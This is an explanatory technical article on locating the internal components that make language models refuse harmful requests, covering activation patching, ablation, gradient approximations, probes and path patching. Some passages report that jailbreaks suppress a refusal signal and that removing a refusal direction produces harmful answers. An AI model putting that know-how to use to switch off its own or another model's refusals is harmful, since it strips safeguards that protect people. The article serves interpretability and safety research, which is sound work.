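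Comparing prompts that differ in too many ways causes another problem, which also affects correlational scores. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask whether a model refuses because it recognizes toxicity or because of something that often accompanies it, such as the mention of a demographic group. If the mention itself makes the model refuse, the component that carries it has a real indirect effect. Patching would correctly identify that component as a cause of refusal, but calling it a detector of harm would be a mistake. Prompts that differ by only one word, such as "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?", leave fewer explanations open.

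### Why the activation contrast is only half of the indirect effect

A linear model shows exactly what the difference in activation leaves out. Let component $i$ have activity $m_i$ on harmless prompts and $m_i + a_i$ on harmful ones, and let each unit of its activity change the output by $b_i$:

$$M_i(x) = m_i + a_i x, \qquad Y = k + c\,x + \sum_i b_i M_i$$

Here $k$ is a constant, and $c$ is any effect of the prompt that bypasses all the listed components. The activation contrast is

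$$M_i(1) - M_i(0) = a_i$$

To get the indirect effect, keep $x = 0$ and change only $M_i$, from $m_i$ to $m_i + a_i$. Every other term of $Y$ stays the same and cancels, which leaves

$$Y(0, M_i(1)) - Y(0, M_i(0)) = b_i(m_i + a_i) - b_i m_i = a_i b_i$$

The contrast measures $a_i$, the effect of the prompt on the component. The indirect effect is $a_i$ multiplied by $b_i$, the effect of the component on the output, and no amount of data on $a_i$ gives information about $b_i$. Cohen's $d$ and probes trained to recognize harmful prompts don't measure $b_i$ either.

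The two rankings agree on a pair of components if the difference in $b$ is not large enough to reverse the difference in $a$. Suppose component 1 has the larger contrast in absolute value, and all four numbers are nonzero. It also has the larger indirect effect exactly when

$$\frac{|b_2|}{|b_1|} < \frac{|a_1|}{|a_2|}$$

In the example, $A$'s contrast is six times $B$'s, so the rankings would agree on this pair if $B$ affected the score less than six times as strongly per unit as $A$. If $A$'s effect were 1 per unit, its indirect effect would be 3, and it would rank above $B$, whose indirect effect is 2. If $A$'s effect were 0.5 per unit, its indirect effect would be 1.5, and it would rank below $B$. Because $A$'s actual effect is zero, it ranks below $B$ however large its contrast is. For a whole list, the rankings are certain to agree if all the $b_i$ have the same nonzero size, or if components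 with larger contrasts also have larger effects per unit.

We have no general reason to expect either condition among neurons, because the size of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. In many networks, doubling the weights that determine a neuron's activation doubles the activation, and halving the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream then cancels the change. The network still gives the same answers, but the neuron's contrast is twice as large. The neuron's indirect effect is unchanged, because $a$ has doubled and $b$ has halved.

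In this model, $b_i$ is simple because no component affects another. In a transformer, $b_i$ must include everything that later components do in response to component $i$, so indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose that $B$ gets its activity from an earlier component $D$, with $D = 1$ on harmful prompts, $D = 0$ on harmless ones, and $B = D/2$. Patching $D$ raises the score by 2, and so does patching $B$, although the total effect is only 2. Both patches capture the same effect at different points on its way to the output. Separating the routes between components requires path patching.

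Removing a component (zero ablation) gives a third result. In the linear model, doing this on the harmful prompt lowers the output by $b_i(m_i + a_i)$, which is the indirect effect $a_i b_i$ plus $b_i m_i$, what the component contributes even on harmless prompts.

| Component | Activation contrast, $a$ | Indirect effect, $ab$ | Drop under zero ablation, $b(m+a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
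| B | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each column correctly measures something different. The contrast shows which components respond to harmful prompts, and $A$ responds most. The indirect effect shows which components carry the difference between harmful and harmless prompts to the refusal score, and only $B$ does. Zero ablation shows which components the score on a harmful prompt depends on, and these are $B$ and $C$. It is a mistake to use one column as evidence for another, such as by calling $A$ responsible for refusals because its contrast is large, or by using $C$ to detect harmful requests because removing it stops the model from refusing them.

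### When the two directions of patching disagree

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, from the harmless prompt into a run on the harmful one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call the procedure in the three steps above denoising. The effect of noising is

$$Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))$$

The names for these effects vary. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) records that Robins and Greenland called the noising quantity the total indirect effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it the natural indirect effect and mentions Pearl's version as an alternative. A reported "natural indirect effect" may therefore be either quantity.

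In a linear model both directions give $ab$, so the choice does not matter. They can differ when the effect of one component depends on the activity of others. The noising effect minus the denoising effect is the interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))$$

The total effect is the sum of the natural direct effect, the natural indirect effect and this interaction. In some cases the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the protein does anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

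The same pattern appears in the refusal example if we add a second component $B'$ with the same activity as $B$, 0.5 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, and let the score depend on either the larger or the smaller of the two activities. The total effect is 2 in every case.

| Refusal score | Denoising $B$ | Noising $B$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4B + C - 3$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| $4\max(B, B') + C - 3$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
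| $4\min(B, B') + C - 3$ | 0 | 2 | +2 |

With the maximum, either component is enough to make the model refuse. Denoising $B$ restores the refusal, but noising $B$ has no effect because $B'$ is still active. With the minimum, the model needs both components to refuse, so denoising $B$ alone does nothing, while noising it removes the refusal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these arrangements as OR and AND gates, and interpret denoising as a test of whether a component's activity is sufficient to restore the behavior and noising as a test of whether it is necessary to maintain it. Using only one of these tests can miss components that are part of the mechanism.

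These disagreements also occur in real models. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for every attention head on five tasks and computed the rank correlation between them, where 1 means identical order. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On other tasks, where the prompts differed more, it was about 0.5 in GPT-2 small and as low as 0.10 in the largest version.

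One of those tasks is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompts used three different names, so no name was repeated. The head with the largest effect by denoising, 2.58 on the logit difference, ranked twelfth by noising, with an effect of 0.29. Nine heads that help the model use the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them did by denoising, because their information is of little use in a run on a prompt with no repeated name.

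Vaidvanathan and colleagues also derived a limit on the size of the interaction. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses the component. Then

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, K$$

where $K$ is the greatest curvature of the rest of the network over the relevant range, that is, how far the network departs from a straight-line response. The interaction is zero if the response is linear, and it is small if the prompts are nearly the same. This explains why Vig and colleagues found little difference between the two directions when they changed one pronoun. Studies of refusal often compare harmful and harmless prompts that have little in common, so they should expect larger interactions and have good reason to report both directions.

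### What to put in a component's place

A component's activity can be replaced with zero, an average over many prompts, or its activity on another prompt. According to Mueller and colleagues, interpretability researchers call the result of any of these replacements an "indirect effect", but only the third matches the definition in mediation analysis. The first two are ablations, which can give different results, as component $C$ shows.

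Replacing $C$ with zero lowers the refusal score on harmful prompts by 2. Replacing it with its average leaves the score unchanged, because $C$ is 2 on every prompt. Using the average removes the information a component's activity carries about the particular prompt but keeps its constant contribution. For $B$, the result depends on which prompts go into the average. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the average is 0.25 and the score drops by 1. With nine harmless prompts for each harmful one, the average is 0.05 and the score drops by 1.8. Two studies could therefore report different effects for the same component only because they used different reference data.

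Zero has no special meaning for most components, and later layers may never have received it during training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that all components in a transformer read from the same residual stream, so setting an irrelevant component to zero can disturb later components that do matter to the task. Zero ablation was so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, offers zero ablation for cases where no contrasting prompt is available, with a warning that it takes the model outside its normal range.

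Averages can have the same problem. A neuron that is always at either 0 or 10 can have an average of 5, a value it never takes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites this kind of concern as the reason some researchers prefer activity from another prompt. But if a component normally indicates the topic, its activity from another prompt indicates the wrong one, and the output may change because of this false information rather than the loss of the true information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls this spoofing. It proposes using the constant that harms performance least, which reduces spoofing but does not always remove it.

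Copying activity from a real prompt can still create a state that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that the activities of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius $r$ around the origin. One prompt gives $(r, 0)$ and another gives $(0, r)$, both on the edge of the circle. Copying the first neuron's activity from the first prompt into a run on the second gives $(r, r)$. That point is outside the circle, $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the center, although each neuron's value is normal on its own. This can happen with any natural range except a rectangle aligned with the neurons, where every combination of normal values is also normal.

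The abnormal states that patching can create do not always affect the result. Grant and colleagues show that they are harmless if the later layers do not respond to the abnormal part. They are dangerous if they activate a pathway that is inactive in ordinary use, particularly if that pathway produces the output the researchers expected. In a study of refusal, a patch might confuse the model enough that it opens with "I'm sorry, I don't understand". A first-token measure could count this as a refusal, leading researchers to conclude that the component causes refusal.

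Zhang and Nanda found evidence of this problem when they compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces a key word with a similar one, and the other adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the word. In a test of factual recall, the largest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. In the task with repeated names, noise made a helpful attention head appear harmful. The head normally attends to the earlier mention of the name, and the noise had largely destroyed that pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words because the model then processes an ordinary sentence.

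The zero ablation of $C$ is somewhat suspect for the same reason. $C$ has an activity of 2 on every prompt, so no ordinary run shows what the model does when $C$ is 0. The formula gives the answer for the invented model, but in a real network the same ablation might show that refusals depend on $C$, or only that the network malfunctions without it. To tell these apart, one can check whether the model still answers unrelated questions normally after the ablation, or reduce the activity in steps and see whether refusals weaken before other abilities do.

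### Estimating the effect from gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and prompt pair. Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda mention as a fast approximation for large models, avoids most of these runs. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a component's activity changes slightly. The estimate of the indirect effect is

$$\big(M(1) - M(0)\big) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial Y}{\partial M}\right|_{x=0}$$

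The first factor is the activation contrast for the pair of prompts, $a$. The second is the gradient from the run on the harmless prompt, which estimates $b$. In a linear model the gradient equals $b$, so the product is exactly $ab$. It gives the correct values of 0, 2 and 0 for the three components in the example.

This takes much less computation because a backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradients for all components at once. Each pair of prompts requires two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many components the model has. For 100 pairs, the method needs 200 runs and 100 backward passes, whereas testing each neuron separately would need millions of runs. A correlational score on the same pairs would need the same 200 runs, so computing the missing factor $b$ adds only the backward passes.

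The approximation assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from one activity to the other. It fails under saturation, where further changes in a component's activity no longer affect the output. Suppose that $B$ can add at most 2 to the refusal score:

$$y = \min(4B, 2) + C - 3$$

On an extremely harmful prompt, let $B$ be 1. The score is 1, and replacing $B$ with its harmless-prompt value of 0 would lower it to $-1$, a drop of 2. But at $B = 1$ the contribution is already at its limit, so the gradient and the estimated effect of noising are both zero. On the harmless prompt, where $B = 0$, the gradient is 4 and the estimated effect of denoising is 4, twice the true value. The noising error is more serious because it makes the component that the refusal depends on appear to have no effect.

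Attention heads can saturate in a similar way. If a head gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in the relevance scores barely alters the weights, but a large change could move the attention elsewhere. Running the approximation in both directions detects some of these cases, including $B$, but does not detect those where the response is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

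A more reliable estimate averages the gradient at several points between the two activities. In the example with the limit, the gradient is 4 over the first half of the range from 0 to 1 and zero over the second half, so the average is 2, which gives the correct effect. Moving one component at a time can make the estimate as accurate as researchers like if they use enough points, but this takes more computation than patching that component directly. Moving all components together takes far less, but each gradient then also reflects the changes in the other components. A practical compromise is to rank components by the gradient estimate in both directions and then patch the highest-ranked ones. Saturated components may have low estimates, so researchers should also patch some components with a large activation contrast and a gradient near zero.

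## Components that track harmful requests without causing refusals

Component $A$ in the invented model has the largest activation contrast of the three, but changing it does not affect the refusal score. Real components can show the same pattern for two reasons. A component may respond to a topic that is common in harmful prompts rather than to the harm itself. Or it may detect harm correctly, but the parts of the model that produce refusals do not use its output.

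### When a topic looks like harm

Suppose that 90% of the harmful prompts in a study concern chemistry, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. The model has an expert that specializes in chemistry. The router selects it for 80% of the tokens in chemistry prompts and 20% of the tokens in other prompts, whether or not the request is harmful. If all prompts are equally long, the expert's average selection rates are

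$$\text{harmful: } 0.9(0.8) + 0.1(0.2) = 0.74, \qquad \text{harmless: } 0.1(0.8) + 0.9(0.2) = 0.26$$

| Prompts | Rate, harmful | Rate, harmless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Other topics | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| All | 0.74 | 0.26 | +0.48 |

A difference of 48 points would put this expert near the top of most rankings, although the expert does not respond to harm. The difference comes entirely from the mix of topics. It equals the gap in the share of chemistry prompts multiplied by the gap in the expert's activity between topics, $(0.9 - 0.1)(0.8 - 0.2) = 0.48$.

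Topic can also hide a component that responds to harm. Suppose the router selects another expert for 40% of tokens in harmful chemistry prompts and 20% in harmless ones. On other topics, it selects the expert for 80% of tokens in harmful prompts and 60% in harmless ones. Within each topic, the expert is 20 points more active on harmful prompts. But its overall averages are 44% on harmful prompts and 56% on harmless ones, so its score is −12 points. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

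One remedy is to compare harmful and harmless prompts within each topic, then average the differences. Another is to weight each prompt by the inverse of the fraction of prompts on its topic that share its label. Suppose there are 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and 90% of the chemistry prompts but only 10% of the others are harmful. Each harmful chemistry prompt then counts $1/0.9$, or about 1.1 times, and each harmful prompt on another topic counts 10 times. After weighting, chemistry makes up half of both the harmful and harmless sets, and the chemistry expert averages 0.5 on each.

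With these weights, ten harmful prompts on other topics supply half of the harmful average, so any oddity in those ten strongly affects the result. If the study had no such prompts, weighting could not fix the comparison. The requirement that every topic include both harmful and harmless prompts is called positivity.

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to adjust for topic in this way, though they studied toxic output rather than refusals. Their example of a confounder is politics, which tends to attract toxic language. They used Bloomz and Phi-3-mini to complete prompts from a public dataset, GPT-4 to label each completion as toxic or non-toxic, and a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into three topics. They then estimated how much of the prompts' effect on toxicity passes through each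 layer's MLP, with and without an adjustment for topic.

The adjustment evened out the MLPs' contributions, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity appeared less localized. If the same is true of refusals, safe behavior may appear concentrated in a few components partly because the test prompts cover a narrow range of topics.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Three topics are very coarse, so prompts within one cluster can still differ in subject. The clusters also had similar rates of toxicity, from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz. A more basic difficulty is that the method requires positivity. Because it estimates indirect effects from ordinary runs, without changing any activations, it needs different prompts that could have produced the same activity in an MLP. But in a language model, the prompt determines the activity. Fotouhi and colleagues compressed the prompts and activations to 25 dimensions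 to make overlaps more likely, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They didn't test whether disabling the MLPs they identified lowers toxicity, leaving that for future work. Without that test, nobody can tell whether the adjusted estimates are closer to the truth than the unadjusted ones.

### Why patching needs matched prompts

Activation patching does not need such weights, because the researchers set the component's activity themselves. Fotouhi and colleagues argue that patching still does not remove the influence of topic, and they are right about the choice of prompts. If the harmful prompt asks about nerve gas and the harmless one about renewing a passport, the component's activity may differ between them because of the intent, the topic or both, and patching transfers the whole difference.

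The linear model makes this precise. Suppose that a chemistry topic raises a component's activity by $a_t$, harmful intent raises it by $a_h$, and each unit of activity raises the refusal score by $b$. Since the indirect effect is the change in activity times $b$, patching gives

$$\text{different topics: } b(a_t + a_h), \qquad \text{same topic: } b\,a_h$$

For the chemistry expert, $a_t = 0.6$ and $a_h = 0$. If $b = 2$ because the model is quicker to refuse anything about chemistry, the mismatched pair gives an effect of 1.2 and the matched pair gives zero. The effect of 1.2 on refusal is real, but the expert does not detect harm, and neither does a component that carries the mention of a demographic group.

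Four prompts are enough to separate the two influences:

| | Chemistry | Passports |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | How do I make nerve gas? | How do I forge a passport? |
| Harmless | How do I make soap? | How do I renew a passport? |

Patching between the two chemistry prompts changes the intent but keeps the topic. Patching between the two harmless prompts changes only the topic, which shows how much the component makes the model refuse chemistry questions regardless of intent. The second result would be useful to a team that wants to reduce needless refusals.

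Harmful and harmless prompts have to match in sentence structure as well as topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate prompts in well-known harmful datasets from ordinary harmless instructions, with more than 98% accuracy. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same innocent content, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%.

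The probes had apparently learned how harmful datasets phrase their requests. A classifier that counts words and short phrases, with no access to the model's activations, did nearly as well on the original test, with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. Researchers who scored neurons by the weights of such a probe could end up with a list of neurons that respond to phrasing.

Wang and colleagues conclude that probing mostly captures shallow patterns rather than the meaning of harmful requests. This is a fair description of their probes, but it does not show that the models have no representation of harm. The harmful and harmless training prompts differed in phrasing as well as content, and a probe uses whatever difference best predicts the labels. Training on harmful prompts together with innocent rewrites of them would remove the phrasing cue and show whether the activations contain information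 beyond phrasing.

Matched sets need checking too, because their harmful and harmless requests can still differ in length. JailbreakBench, a standard test set, pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes, such as defamation. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that the harmful requests average 86 characters and the harmless ones 74. Given one of each at random, someone who guessed that the longer one was harmful would be right about 65% of the time.

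The same study shows that testing a probe on rewritten versions of its training prompts can overstate its accuracy. The researchers trained a probe for harm on the plain text of these requests, then tested it on the same requests with some Latin letters replaced by Cyrillic lookalikes. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on all four models. When they tested it on requests that were not in its training data in any form, its scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The probe had largely learned to recognize individual requests, so the researchers withdrew the result. They had hoped to learn whether the altered letters destroy a model's information about harm or leave it intact but unused, but they could not tell.

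### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Matched prompts can show that a component responds to harm, but not that the model uses this response when it refuses. For example, a model needs some representation of danger to correctly answer a user who asks whether a request is dangerous, and the components involved may have no part in refusals.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested whether a model's recognition of harm and its decision to refuse are the same thing internally. They compared the model's activity at the last token of the user's request with its activity at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. They chose these positions because removing the formatting tokens made models much less likely to refuse.

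A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so content and response usually go together. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the request, the exceptions resembled other prompts with the same content, so an answered harmful request was close to the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the prompt, they resembled other prompts with the same response, so an answered harmful request was close to the answered harmless ones.

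The researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them is only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later found this separation in five model families, most clearly in late layers.

The harmfulness and refusal directions are different, but adding either one to the model's activity made it refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

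The unchanged "No" is weak evidence on its own, because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless request and the kind of word that a refusal direction might promote. A request to make a bomb is a better test because the right answer is "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". A signal that the request is dangerous would have supported "Certainly", so the refusal direction seems to promote refusal words rather than signal harm.

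This also bears on an objection that the researchers raise in an online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A model might answer a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless. The activity at the end of the prompt could then still represent harm, but mistakenly, and so match the response. The bomb example counts against this explanation. It also suggests that the refusal direction may be narrower than its name implies. In the comments on the summary, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely.

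Recognition probably still contributes to refusal on ordinary prompts, since adding the harmfulness direction caused refusals. But Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong, and that training a model to accept harmful instructions has little effect on the harmfulness signal. Contrasting harmful and harmless prompts could therefore identify much the same "safety" components before and after a model stops refusing.

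### Two accurate probes with unequal effects

A probe trained on the model's response instead of the prompt's content may still find something the model doesn't use. Kazei (2026) gives an example in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, though it concerns refusals for lack of knowledge, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023...", which may work differently from safety refusals.

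Kazei trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict, from the activity at the end of a question, whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. One probe read the final residual stream before the model's last normalization, a step that rescales the vector, and another read it afterwards. They were almost equally accurate, at 88.9% and 89.4%. Kazei then added each probe's direction, scaled to the same size, to the residual stream on questions that the model had answered wrongly. The second probe's direction changed the first token to a typical refusal opening in 92% of cases, compared with 41% for the first probe's.

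Even the 41% may be mostly due to the size of the intervention. On a smaller set of questions, control directions unrelated to refusal produced refusal openings in up to 40% of cases at similar strengths.

Refusals and wrong answers differ in many ways, so many directions can separate them. The model's next token may depend on only a few of those differences. These two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.49, so they overlapped only partly.

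The words linked to an individual pattern of activity can also be a poor guide to what the pattern causes. Kazei used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity down into thousands of simpler patterns. One pattern linked to apologies was active on 97% of the refusals, but adding it to the residual stream produced no openings with "Sorry" or "Oops" in 60 attempts. At the higher of two strengths, 13 of 30 responses opened with "There", another common start to this model's refusals.

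The stronger probe direction also influenced whole responses less than first tokens. On 30 wrongly answered questions, a push of similar size produced a refusal opening 97% of the time, but only 30% of the full responses were refusals. In the others, the model typically began with something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the response to begin with "As", without changing the model's activity, led to refusals in 37% of cases. The direction therefore seems to control the opening words, while the rest of the model determines what follows.

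### Labeling prompts by response

Response labels still have an advantage over content labels, as another invented example shows. A model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. Its harm detector has an activity of 1 on every harmful prompt and 0 on every harmless one. Its refusal component has an activity of 1 when the model refuses and 0 when it answers.

| Comparison of average activity | Harm detector | Refusal component |
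|---|---|---|
| Harmful minus harmless | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Refused minus answered, all prompts | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Refused minus answered, harmful prompts only | 0 | 1.00 |

The detector ranks first when prompts are labeled by content, as harmful or harmless. When they are labeled by response, as refused or answered, the refusal component ranks first, but the detector still scores high because 80 of the 90 refused prompts are harmful. Comparing refused and answered prompts within the harmful set reduces the detector's score to zero.

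This comparison needs harmful prompts that the model answers, and a well-trained model may answer very few. If it refuses 98 of 100, the average for answered prompts depends on two examples. Jailbreaks can supply more, but they usually differ from plain requests in length and style, and a component may respond to those differences.

The prompts that a model refuses differ systematically from those it answers. In Kazei's data, all 147 refusals were responses to questions about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all such questions name a year. A neuron that only detects recent years would predict these refusals well. To control for this, Kazei repeated the analysis on post-cutoff questions alone, where the probe was still 9.6 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question. The difference in average activity between refused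 and wrongly answered questions was less reliable because it also reflected the subject of the questions and how recent the events were.

Comparing a refusal with an answer to the same prompt removes every difference between prompts. Chua and colleagues removed a refusal direction to get a harmful response to each prompt the model would otherwise refuse, then compared activity over the first 32 tokens of the refusal and the harmful response. But like the routing counts over supplied replies, this comparison introduces differences between the responses, such as apologetic wording. Sampling two responses from the unmodified model has the same problem, because their activity is identical up to the end of the prompt and can differ only once the response has begun.

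Response labels also can't show whether a component contributes to a decision or only reflects one that other components have made, a problem that came up with the probes in *BASIS*. A copy of the refusal component that had no effect on the output would get the same score as the original in every row of the table, so telling the two apart would require an intervention.

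## Path patching and causal scrubbing

In the invented model, patching $B$ has the same effect on the refusal score as patching $D$, the earlier component that activates $B$. This doesn't show that $D$ acts only through $B$, because patching a whole component measures its combined effect along all routes to the output. It can identify several causes of refusal without showing how they are connected. A team repairing a model that has stopped refusing needs to know the connections, because the fault could be in the component that detects harm or in the one that should respond to it.

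### Patching a single path

Path patching measures the effect along one route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to find out how GPT-2 small picks the right name in the task with repeated names. The researcher chooses a sender, the component whose influence is in question, and a receiver, a later component that it might influence. Applied to refusal, the procedure is:

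1. Run the model on a harmful prompt and on a matching harmless one, and save the activity of every component in both runs.
2. Run it on the harmful prompt again. Give the sender its activity from the harmless prompt, and freeze every other attention head at its activity from the harmful prompt. Record what the receiver computes from these inputs.
3. Run it on the harmful prompt once more, with the receiver set to the recorded value. The sender keeps its normal activity, and everything after the receiver responds as usual.

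The effect of the path from sender to receiver is the drop in the refusal score from the ordinary run on the harmful prompt to the last run. Freezing the other heads in step 2 keeps the sender's change from reaching the receiver through them. In step 3, that change can reach the output only through the receiver. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the drop is the sender's direct effect on the output.

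Wang and colleagues froze attention heads but let the MLPs recompute, so a "direct" effect in their results bypasses all other attention heads but may pass through MLPs.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output. Three heads in the later layers had a large direct effect in favor of the right name, and two had a large direct effect against it. They then made the three helpful heads the receivers and found four earlier heads that influence what those three attend to. When they patched this path, the three heads attended more to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Repeating this process led to an account with 26 heads in seven groups.

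### A head that detects harm and a head that writes the refusal

In the invented model, let $D$ be a head that detects harm and $B$ a later head that writes the refusal. As before, $B = D/2$, $C = 2$ and the refusal score is $y = 4B + C - 3$.

| Patch into the run on the harmful prompt | $D$ | $B$ | Refusal score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | – |
| All of $D$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
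| Path from $D$ to the output, $B$ frozen | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Path from $D$ to $B$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The detector $D$ has the largest possible total effect and no direct effect on the output. A method that ranks heads by what they add to the final residual stream would put $D$ at the bottom, even though the model would never refuse without it.

Path patching can also reveal effects that partly cancel. Suppose that $D$ activates another head, $N = D/2$, which works against refusal, and that $y = 6B - 2N + C - 3$. The score is still 1 on harmful prompts and $-1$ on harmless ones, and patching all of $D$ still changes it by 2. Path patching separates this change into an effect of 3 through $B$ and an effect of $-1$ through $N$. Disabling $N$ would raise the score on harmful prompts to 2, which cannot be inferred from the total effect of $D$ alone.

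### Testing many paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from the prompt to the output. They rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the prompt. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the residual stream. Written out in full, with a subscript for each copy of the prompt $x$, the output is

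$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each of the four copies feeds one path. To test whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ wrote, a researcher replaces $x_3$ with a different prompt and leaves the other three copies alone. To test whether a set of paths is enough to produce a behavior, the researcher replaces the prompt on all the other paths. The score is

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when the other paths get a different prompt}}{\text{average change when every path gets a different prompt}}$$

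Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to check a well-known account of how small transformers continue patterns from earlier in the text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, a model predicts "athan". In the simplest account, one head records at each token which token came before it, and a later head uses these records to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed. The paths in this account explained only 28.2% of the behavior of the later heads in a two-layer model. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, allowing matches on several tokens, and accounting for one head's tendency to repeat earlier words raised the figure to 73.5%.

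A large model has too many paths to test them all. Each attention or MLP block doubles the number of paths, since a path can go through the block or around it. A model with 32 layers has 64 blocks and therefore $2^{64}$ paths, about 18 billion billion, even without treating attention heads separately.

Researchers usually score edges instead, which are connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Scoring every edge exactly still takes too many runs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) and *C-ΔΘ* (2026) both study refusal with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients averaged between two runs. *C-ΔΘ* measures how much each edge changes the model's next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, then averages the absolute values. This removes the sign, so an edge that opposes refusal, like the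 one from $D$ to $N$, can rank alongside edges that support it.

### Path-level evidence on refusal

Few studies have traced how refusals form from one component to the next, and the most detailed date from 2026. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention in earlier layers affects refusal through MLPs in later layers. Using 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they replaced the output of attention in a group of earlier layers with its output on the other prompt in the pair, and measured the shift in a score that compares refusing with complying tokens. They then repeated the run while holding the MLPs in selected later layers at their original values. The part of the shift that disappeared had passed through those MLPs.

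| Model, without reasoning | Harmful activity into harmless run | Harmless activity into harmful run | Same test with randomly chosen later MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% blocked | No reliable shift to block | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 69% | 30% and 30% |
| Gemma4-12B | 82% | 87% | 74% and 84% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 11% | Not tested |

In three of the four models, most of the shift passed through later MLPs. In Gemma4-12B, holding randomly chosen later MLPs at their original values blocked nearly as much of the shift as holding the selected ones, so the selected layers do not seem to be special. When Weng and colleagues held attention in the later layers at its original values instead, the shift fell by 19% in Gemma4-12B but grew in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The shift could grow if some later heads counteracted the change, like $N$ in the example.

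Because so much of the effect passes through MLPs, the same attention head could have a large direct effect if a study lets the MLPs recompute and almost none if it freezes them.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) examines a different link, from heads that detect harm to later heads that write the refusal. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads, but this result needs a further test, mainly because removal can disrupt later layers in general. The paper's own concern is that an earlier common cause might explain the result, which seems unlikely because removing a head cannot change what happened earlier in the same run. The researchers then swapped the detection heads' output between matched harmful and neutral prompts and measured how much the refusal heads contributed to a refusal direction.

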